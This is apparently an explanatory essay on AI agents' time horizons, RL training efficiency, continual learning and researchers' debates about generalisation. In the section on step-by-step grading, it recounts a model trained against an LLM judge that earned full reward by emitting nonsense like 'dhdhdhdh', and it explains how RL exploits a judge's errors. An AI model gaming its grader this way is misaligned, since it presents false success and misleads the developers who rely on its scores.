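| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 h |
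| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | – | At least 16 h |

METR's figures are rough. Its range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by more than half when METR added tasks in January 2026, although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated its figures for recent models by up to about a fifth, so the values of 3 h 34 min and 5 h 20 min are probably somewhat too high. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length.

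Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They attributed the increase mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, a kind of recovery that LeCun's formula leaves out. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by other organisations were nearer to four months. Forecasters who expect AGI soon often extrapolate this trend.

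Each doubling of task length may not be equally difficult for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This suggests that some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier to achieve. It doesn't suggest a slowdown after 2025, because the leading models were already past the easy range by then.

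### From 50% to 99%

Most jobs require people to succeed at far more than half of their tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately. Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

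Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of T hours completes a task of t hours with probability 0.5^(t/T). Its 80% horizon is about T/3, its 90% horizon about T/7, and its 99% horizon about T/70.

Suppose an employer wants an agent to succeed 99% of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, solving 0.5^(8/T) = 0.99 gives T = 8 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 552 hours. Growing from a 16-hour horizon to 552 hours takes log₂(552/16) ≈ 5.1 doublings, or about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 36 if it doubles every seven. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. These figures are calculated from Ord's model, and he did not make these forecasts himself.

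| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53 hours | 1.7 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 552 hours | 5.1 | 20 months | 36 months |
| 99.9% | 5,540 hours | 8.4 | 34 months | 59 months |
| 99.99% | 55,400 hours | 11.8 | 47 months | 82 months |

After 99%, each further nine takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster speed and 23 at the slower one. The slower speed roughly matches what Karpathy remembers from Tesla. His march of nines and METR's rising curve can therefore describe the same progress. Even if each nine takes equal work, the wait could be a few years or a decade, depending on how fast the horizon grows and how many nines the job requires.

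Karpathy's example, an intern, may not need many nines of reliability. In METR's tests, human professionals succeeded at only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, although they had less background knowledge than someone doing their usual job. An employer might be satisfied with 90% from an intern whose work is checked, but would want several more nines from an agent that makes payments unsupervised.

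Evidence suggests that Ord's model overestimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with high reliability. It predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours and 9 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR's figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Fitting the kind of curve that METR uses to this figure and a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours raises the target in the example from 552 hours to about 1,840. Reaching it would require 6.8 doublings, which would take 27 months at the faster speed and 48 at the slower one.

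Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible Weibull curve to METR's data. For every model, the fit showed agents doing worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant rate would imply. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, and that 99% horizons are probably shorter than he had thought. The Weibull gives 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and the data don't settle which curve to use. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so the choice of curve alone can change the predicted wait for a given 99% horizon by 17 months if horizons double every four months, or 30 months if they double every seven. Ord called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

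Zhao disputes Ord's inference about how the risk of failure changes during a single task. If some tasks are harder than others, the risk across all tasks can appear to decline over time even when it stays constant within each one, because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures. Ord had pointed this out in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate differences in difficulty from changes in risk during a task, and found no model whose results clearly showed a declining risk. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise, as it would if errors compounded.

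That would somewhat support LeCun, but it depends on several assumptions that Zhao could not check. In METR's newer data, the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. A rising risk could also mean that longer tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture. Zhao thinks settling the question will take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths or score errors step by step, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

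It may matter more to an employer that failures tend to cluster in particular tasks. If an agent always fails at the same third of its assignments, the employer can identify those and give them to a person, but if it fails at random, someone has to check all of its work.

### What the test tasks leave out

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Each is self-contained, with precise instructions and a result that a computer can score. Many jobs require dealing with colleagues and knowing a project's history, and produce results that a computer can't score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. The trends there were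 similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly between domains.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

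*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of OpenAI researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be roughly three hours or less, compared with the 16 hours that METR reported for a different company's model in May. Starting the earlier calculation from 3 hours instead of 16 would add 2.4 doublings, or 10 months at the faster speed and 17 at the slower one.

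But these figures don't fit simple compounding. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%, but the agents managed 35%. The type of work made a bigger difference than the length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

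The agents also improved quickly. In March they had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so by October they were doing better on tasks twice as long. But Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task they could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He compared only a few months of data from one company. If reliability keeps lagging in this way, agents will be able to attempt much longer work well before employers can stop checking it, which is close to what Karpathy expected based on his years at Tesla.

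## Can language models learn from their own work?

Employers usually check a new employee's work less closely over time because people learn from their mistakes. An agent that also learned from its mistakes might become reliable at a particular job before its developer releases a better model. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that language models were poor at this. Models do train on their own attempts at problems, but he thinks they learn very little from each attempt with the usual method. After training ends, a model has no way to permanently retain what it learns at work.

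### Learning from the final answer

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three are correct. A checking program gives those three a reward of 1 and the other 97 a reward of 0. In a common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training program then subtracts the average reward, 0.03, from each attempt's reward to get its advantage, which is 0.97 for a success and −0.03 for a failure. Training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones slightly less likely.

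Researchers call the rule for changing the weights a policy gradient. For N attempts at a problem x, it is:

(1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | x, earlier tokens of attempt i)

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, yᵢₜ is the token at position t in that attempt, and π is the probability the model gave to that token. ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The formula adds up one push for every token, and each push is up or down depending only on how the whole attempt turned out. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that the advantage is the same at every position. If the final answer is right, a token that starts a wrong turn gets the same advantage, 0.97, as the one that solves the problem.

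Over enough attempts, wrong turns should appear more often in failures than in successes, so the method moves the weights in a useful direction on average, but with a lot of noise. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He told Patel that a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and that once they found a solution, they would review which parts had gone well.

Information theory can measure how much information a model gets from learning whether an attempt succeeded. If the model succeeds with probability p, it gets on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per attempt. For p = 0.03, that is 0.152 + 0.043, or about 0.19 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model gets one bit for roughly every 51,000 tokens it writes.

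Patel's essay *bits per sample* uses the same formula to explain why this kind of training needs problems of the right difficulty. An attempt gives the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each attempt gives about 0.011 bits, and around 90% of batches of 100 attempts contain no success. Every advantage in such a batch is zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

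### Two independent counts

A few days before Karpathy's interview appeared, Ord compared reinforcement learning (RL) with pretraining in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token of text can carry at most about 16 bits, but once a model predicts text fairly well, the next token gives it only about 3. In RL, an attempt at a hard maths problem often takes more than 10,000 tokens and yields at most one bit. Ord guessed that a task that takes a person 90 minutes might need a million tokens. He concluded that the switch from pretraining to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

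Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and pretraining may fall well short of its limit. Patel calculated in the interview that the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 can store only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. If the model kept no more than that, pretraining's lead over a 10,000-token maths attempt drops from a factor of 30,000 to about 700, which is still large.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested a consequence of the same arithmetic. If RL gives a model so little information, a small set of adjustable numbers, or parameters, should be able to hold all of it. The company used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. One training run used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, learned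 as well as a model whose weights were all trained. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to score 91% on a set of grade-school maths problems by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes.

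### Why so few bits can be enough

Karpathy's straw seems to describe a real limit, but reinforcement learning (RL) works despite it. Hübotter and colleagues used an improved version of GRPO as a baseline, which learned only from whether each answer was right. Within five hours on a machine with four processors, it raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 41% to 74.5% on undergraduate chemistry questions. At a much larger scale, the same kind of training produced models that can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Karpathy himself said that everything before RL was much worse, because models could only imitate people, while RL lets them find solutions no person had shown them.

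*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, suggests that the relevance of the bits a model learns from matters more than their number. Most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to a given task, whereas the reward only carries information about that task. Developers can also train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives it a signal at every token. Counting bits implies that this should work far better than RL, but according to the essay it works less well. The essay gives no figures, though Morris and colleagues found something similar when training by imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same maths score.

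A few bits of well-targeted information can only help a model that is already close to succeeding. Thirteen numbers are too few to encode grade-school arithmetic, so training them must have brought out an ability that was already in the other 8 billion. Qwen2.5 is also a favourable case, because its pretraining data is known to have improved its maths, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds. Thinking Machines Lab avoided using it in their main RL experiments for this reason. For a job that a model can't yet do at all, developers first have to train it on examples that resemble the work until it sometimes succeeds. If labs train models for office jobs one at a time, they will have to repeat this preparation for each job.

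*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys the evidence on how far the gains spread and finds it mixed. RL can't reinforce an answer the model never produces, and training on a limited number of attempts can narrow the range of answers it gives. But long training runs can make rare good solutions common. The ProRL project reported that such training extended what a model could do on some difficult coding tasks, while gains levelled off on others. In controlled experiments, RL training on maths also preserved or improved several unrelated abilities more reliably than training by imitation.

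*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that models trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved at maths and code almost as much as models trained on maths with an answer checker. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. When models trained with an answer checker, their gains on open-ended requests soon levelled off, whatever requests they practised on. The experiments covered single replies without extended reasoning, so they don't show what happens in long agent tasks. The results fit Karpathy's observation that years of progress in programming had done little to improve models' jokes.

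Ord expects this narrowness to get worse. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 turned out to have abilities their developers hadn't looked for. He thinks models that improve mainly through RL will keep getting better at what the labs choose to practise, but will show fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. He calls this a hypothesis, but it matters for anyone who forecasts from benchmarks, because labs tend to practise what benchmarks measure.

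### Marking every step

An obvious remedy is to grade each step of the work, which researchers call process supervision. Patel asked why it hadn't already replaced training on final answers. Karpathy replied that a program can easily compare a final answer with the correct one, but nobody has an answer key for a partial solution. Steps are hard to grade because an approach that fails may still have been reasonable to try, and a correct line of algebra may not help solve the problem.

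Labs have therefore tried using another language model as the judge. Karpathy described a case where this seemed to work very well, until the reward suddenly jumped and the model being trained appeared to have solved maths completely. People who read its solutions found that they began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like that had appeared in the judge's training data, and the judge happened to give it full marks.

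The developers can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but that corrects the judge only on that string and others like it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of just eight tokens, and a judge can learn from only a tiny fraction of them. It will misjudge some of the rest, and RL finds those errors efficiently because it makes any nonsense that earns a high score more likely. Karpathy thought a lab could train against a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He thought repeated fixes would probably make the errors harder to find, though he wasn't sure, and he expected the field to need several new ideas.

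Some of the 2026 work uses feedback that the task already provides. When a program crashes, the computer reports the error and the line where it happened, but ordinary RL reduces this to a reward of zero. SDPO, a method from Hübotter and colleagues, shows the model the error message and has it reread its failed attempt. The method then compares each token's new probability with its old one. Tokens whose probability fell become less likely in future attempts, and the others change little or become more likely. This is close to the review that Karpathy said people do and models don't.

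On competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with the improved GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. When the only feedback was right or wrong, SDPO compared failed attempts with successful ones and averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. But on biology questions, GRPO was about three points ahead after five hours.

Other groups have changed the method. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a model correct its answer after a written critique, then trains it to give the corrected answer the first time. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the model's hindsight determines only by how much. This should make a mistaken self-assessment less likely to push training in the wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning from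 Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies a remaining weakness in SDPO, which may not account for how choosing one token affects later tokens.

All of this lets a model learn more from each attempt at programming, where failures come with explanations. It helps less with work like choosing a good flashcard question, where software can't identify what went wrong.

### Working memory without sleep

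Karpathy also objects to what happens after training. He compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, because training compresses trillions of tokens into far fewer parameters. The context window, which holds the text a model is currently working with, is more like working memory. A model can often describe a book roughly correctly from its weights, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its context window.

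By Patel's rough estimate, Llama 3 stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much as its weights can hold per token of training text. This exaggerates the gap, since the token itself carries at most about 16 bits and most of the stored data is intermediate results. Still, it helps explain why models seem to learn so much faster within a conversation than in training.

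A language model starts each conversation from the same weights. Karpathy thinks the human brain somehow turns the day's events into lasting changes during sleep, and he said that language models have no equivalent. They would need a stage in which they review and think through what happened, generate practice material from it and train on that. Each user might then have a small personal add-on to the weights, like the LoRA add-ons that Thinking Machines Lab tested.

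One obstacle is that the practice material a model writes for itself lacks variety. Its thoughts about a chapter may look excellent, but if it writes them ten times, they will be nearly the same each time. Karpathy calls such output "silently collapsed", because no single sample reveals the problem. A model that keeps training on its own output gets worse as the variety shrinks further. Developers could reward variety directly, but he expects that a model pushed too far would drift away from normal language and start inventing words. He also thinks labs haven't tried very hard, since most of what customers want doesn't require variety. He first said there might be no fundamental solution, but when Patel pressed him, he wasn't sure the problem was that fundamental.

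Collapse doesn't rule out all learning from self-generated text. RL also trains a model on its own attempts, but an outside check decides which ones to reinforce. Karpathy's warning applies most to reflection, which has no such check.

### A mind with fewer facts

Karpathy also thinks models memorise too much. A language model can recite a string of random characters after seeing it once or twice in training, which no person could do. He considers people's poor memory an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns. Too much memorisation may be why the coding agents kept reverting to familiar code in nanochat.

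He would like to remove most of the facts from a model and keep what he calls the cognitive core, its methods for reasoning and solving problems. The model would recognise when it lacked a fact and look it up. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough, compared with about a trillion for the largest models of 2025. He argued that those models use much of their size to memorise an internet that is mostly rubbish, so a lab could use existing models to pick out better training text and train a smaller model on it.

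Patel thought even a billion parameters might be too many, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion, was already far better than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had over a trillion. Models can therefore shrink a lot without losing ability, but the smaller ones still know a great many facts, so the trend doesn't show that reasoning can be separated from knowledge. Karpathy accepted that the core would need some basic knowledge, because a system that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. Nobody knows how much the judgment of doctors or accountants depends on facts they no longer notice using.

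### Notes instead of new weights

Many agents now write down what they have learned, save procedures that worked and search these files when they start a new task, while their weights stay the same. If this works well enough, an agent may not need continual learning in Karpathy's sense to be employable.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested the idea on 97 tasks with Mistral Large, a French language model. Without memory, the agent succeeded at 6.4% of attempts. With a store of notes from its own experience it succeeded at 10.3%, and with stored instruction at 17.0%. With notes built up by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, it reached 28.9%. Notes helped, and their quality mattered a lot, but the agent still failed most of the time. It also lost some of what it had learned, keeping 88% of the solutions it had found through experience but only 65% of those it owed to instruction.

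*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested the strongest commercial models on harder work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an agent reviews fixes for a chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, tests their security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments rely on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks. It received feedback and a second try whenever it failed an assignment.

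These scores are a weaker measure of learning than the benchmark's name suggests. An agent that fails the first assignment automatically fails the other four. A pass requires meeting every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, so one grading error is enough to fail perfect work. The grader is a model that agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items. If the disagreements were spread at random, only about 43% of 27-item checklists would have none (0.969²⁷).

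Claude Opus 5 also didn't obviously get worse as the assignments went on. Of the tasks where it passed the first assignment, it passed the second in 66%. The corresponding figures for the third, fourth and fifth were 69%, 85% and 70%. Experience may have made up for the growing difficulty, or the harder tasks may just have dropped out already. Finding out would require running the same agent with its memory wiped before each task, and *Continual Learning Exam* didn't include that comparison.

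Notes also have inherent limits. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B. One of them, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the model's score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the switch to biology. Only SDFT, which changes the weights but pulls the model towards its previous version, ended at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

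The results differed when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. With GEPA, the model learned the most new facts but got worse at answering questions about things that had stayed the same. SDFT did worse still, halving the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. GRPO updated facts without that damage, but it went wrong when the reward was noisy, as when the model had to predict share prices from company reports. No method did well in every situation. The experiments used a small model with its extended reasoning switched off, and larger models may behave differently. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow, and tries to limit it by mixing stored experiences from past work into each update.

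As of October 2026, no one has published a demonstration of a frontier model that changes its own weights over months of ordinary work and keeps its other abilities. Karpathy acknowledged that the labs may have private results. It is also unclear how an agent should decide what to learn when no program can score its work, because notes and weight updates can both preserve mistakes as easily as lessons.

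How much this delays a digital intern depends on the job. A company's filing rules are easy to write down, and better software for keeping notes could arrive within a year or two. An editor's sense of which paragraph to cut is much harder to write down, and people seem to acquire it through practice that changes how they read. Karpathy expects researchers to add this kind of learning to language models eventually, while Sutskever and Sutton think it will require a different approach.

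## Why do Sutskever, Sutton, Silver and Chollet want new methods?

Sutskever thinks language models have a deeper problem than failing to learn on the job, which better notes might fix. The deeper problem already affects them in training. He told Patel in November 2025 that he found it very confusing that the models did so well on hard tests when their economic impact was so far behind. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model replies with an apology and a fix, but the fix introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that out, the model replies with another apology and brings back the first bug.

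Sutskever considered two explanations for why models do better on tests than at real work. One is that reinforcement learning (RL) makes them too single-minded. The other is the way labs choose what to train on. Pretraining uses all the text a lab can get, so it requires little choice. For RL, labs have to build practice tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the tests on which they want their next model to look good. A model could then do very well on those tests without getting much better at real work. That would only happen if practice at one task did little to improve performance on others, and he considers this the fundamental fault. The models, he said, "generalize dramatically worse than people".

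### Two students of competitive programming

Sutskever compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said the models are an even more extreme case than the first student, because a lab collects every competition problem there has ever been, generates more and trains on all of them.

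Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. That answer doesn't explain much. The second student has also spent years at school, so the 100 hours don't include all of their practice.

Patel suggested that childhood might be the human version of pretraining. Sutskever saw some similarity, but thought the amounts of data were too different. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 110 million by age fifteen. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. This counts only language, though, and LeCun thinks what a child sees is a much richer source of data.

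Another possibility is that people learn quickly because evolution has already given them most of what they need. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them reliably, so he concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

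This is a reasonable inference, but evolution may have prepared people for things that mathematics relies on, such as following rules and keeping track of objects. If so, people's apparently better learning method is partly a better starting point, which more or better pretraining might supply.

Sutskever said one technique that could help is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to try it again. Patel mentioned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found it hard to learn such estimates for long chains of reasoning. Sutskever thought this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

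Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve as a value function in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Even so, Sutskever doesn't think a value function is the missing idea. He said labs can get the same results without one, only more slowly.

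Sutskever has an opinion about what the missing idea is but wouldn't tell Patel, because companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. Outsiders can therefore examine his account of the problem but not his solution. He takes people as proof that a machine could generalise well, though he says neurons may do more computing than researchers think.

### The age of research

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. Scaling suited companies as a low-risk investment because they knew that putting more data and computing power into a larger network would produce a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects researchers to go back to trying many different ideas, this time with much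 bigger computers.

Sutskever also thinks researchers can test new ideas fairly cheaply. AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion, and he said that larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. He added that the transformer only became the standard design after people had tried it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small lab that found the right idea could therefore still need a lot of money to find out that it was right.

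Sutskever forecasts that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He pictures something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. He didn't explain how he chose the range. Since he says nobody knows how to build such a system, he can't have based the range on a schedule of known engineering work.

Sutskever later clarified in a post on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and that progress wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This is milder than his remark to Patel that the current approach would peter out, and the higher test scores of 2026 don't contradict this view. A better test would be whether a larger model of the current kind can learn an unfamiliar trade with about as much practice as a person needs.

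### Learning without a goal

Sutton objects to training on text in the first place. He told Patel that he uses the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so nothing in a conversation can show the model that it was wrong, and it can't learn from the conversation.

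Patel thought that imitating people might at least give a model good initial beliefs, which it could then improve through experience. Sutton replied that a belief has to be about something that can turn out to be true or false, and that text prediction provides no such truth. Patel pointed out that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton agreed, but said that if the user replied differently, the model wouldn't be surprised in any meaningful sense, because it wouldn't change.

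Patel's best counterexample was mathematics, where language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after developers trained them to get problems right, which looks like a goal. Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He said mathematics is different because it only involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world.

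Given this concession, Sutton's argument about goals applies to pretraining but not to everything the labs do afterwards. A coding agent that runs its program and gets an error, for example, learns from something other than human opinion. Sutton can still object that the lab has to arrange such lessons in advance, and that they stop once training ends.

He thinks no lab can arrange enough of them. The world is too big, and a new employee is useful largely because of what they learn about particular clients and colleagues after they start. His alternative has four parts. A policy chooses what to do, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component identifies the current situation, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. Someone building a company might wait ten years for the final reward, but the value function's estimate rises whenever success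 becomes more likely, which rewards the steps along the way.

Patel asked whether a reward could carry enough information for someone to learn a whole job. Sutton said most of the learning wouldn't come from the reward. The transition model would learn from everything the system senses, by comparing its predictions with what happened. In principle, this addresses Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning gets too little information from rewards.

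### Is it a mistake to start from human knowledge?

Many researchers would accept most of this and add Sutton's kind of learning to a language model. Patel asked Sutton several times why that wouldn't work. Sutton's answer comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the essay as saying that the biggest advances have come from machines that learn with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge, while researchers keep trying to build their own intuitions into algorithms.

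People often cite the essay in favour of scaling language models, which use a lot of computing power. Sutton thinks these models also build in a lot of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because researchers become psychologically attached to the approach.

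AlphaZero supports his view, since it learned Go without human games and, as Patel himself said, would beat AlphaGo every time. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Silver worked on, is evidence for the other side. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Only about a thousandth of its proofs came from humans, but starting with them doesn't seem to have held it back.

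Sutton's other argument is based on how animals, including humans, learn. He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from first principles how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this, but considered imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

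Karpathy gave Patel a different reply the following month, arguing that the animals Sutton admires don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error, because evolution built the ability in. AI researchers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute that gives a network something to start from, though he doesn't claim that the two processes work alike.

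Karpathy's argument that a learner needs a head start seems a good answer to the claim that text is the wrong starting point. It is a weaker answer to Sutskever, whose examples are skills that evolution did little to prepare people for directly. One could agree with Karpathy and still think that current models make poor use of their head start.

Sutton also agrees with Sutskever about generalisation. He told Patel that gradient descent will find a solution to the problems it is given, but that nothing in it favours a solution that also works well on new problems. As an example of bad generalisation, he cited the way models forget earlier training when they are trained on something new. When models do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Patel objected that coding agents were getting better at choosing designs that programmers like, even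 though a program can meet its specification in many ways. Sutton replied that nothing in the models would cause them to generalise well, and again credited the people who adjust them.

He was just as blunt about his own field, saying "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He knows of few automated techniques that encourage transfer, and a system that learned only from experience would need one as much as a language model does.

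### Silver's era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is more conciliatory than Sutton was five months later. Silver and Sutton wrote that the move to learning from experience might already have begun, even for language models, and that existing technology was a powerful enough foundation if researchers chose the right algorithms. They also defined RL broadly, to include systems that adapt by changing their weights or by using feedback held in their context. Under that definition, an agent that reads an error message and tries again is already doing a little of what they want.

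Their central argument is that much language-model training relies on people to rate answers without seeing what would happen if someone acted on them. The model therefore can't discover a strategy that the raters would fail to appreciate. In January 2026, Kahn illustrated this with a move from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but it later proved key to winning. A human rater might have trained the program not to play it.

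Silver and Sutton want AI systems to be rewarded based on the consequences of their actions. For example, they would have a cake recipe judged by someone who has eaten the cake rather than by an expert who has only read the recipe. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep, heart rate and activity over many months. A second network would decide how much each measurement counts towards the user's goal, and adjust those weights when the user was dissatisfied.

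Feedback from the real world can be slow. AlphaProof could produce 100 million proofs because a computer checked them. A health assistant that waits a month to see whether its advice worked gets twelve results a year from each person. A million users would provide twelve million results, but users also change jobs, fall ill and have children, so it would often be unclear what effect the advice had. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from simulations with one clear reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents that can use computers and tools to make this possible, but their essay includes no experiment outside games, mathematics and similar settings to show how well it would work.

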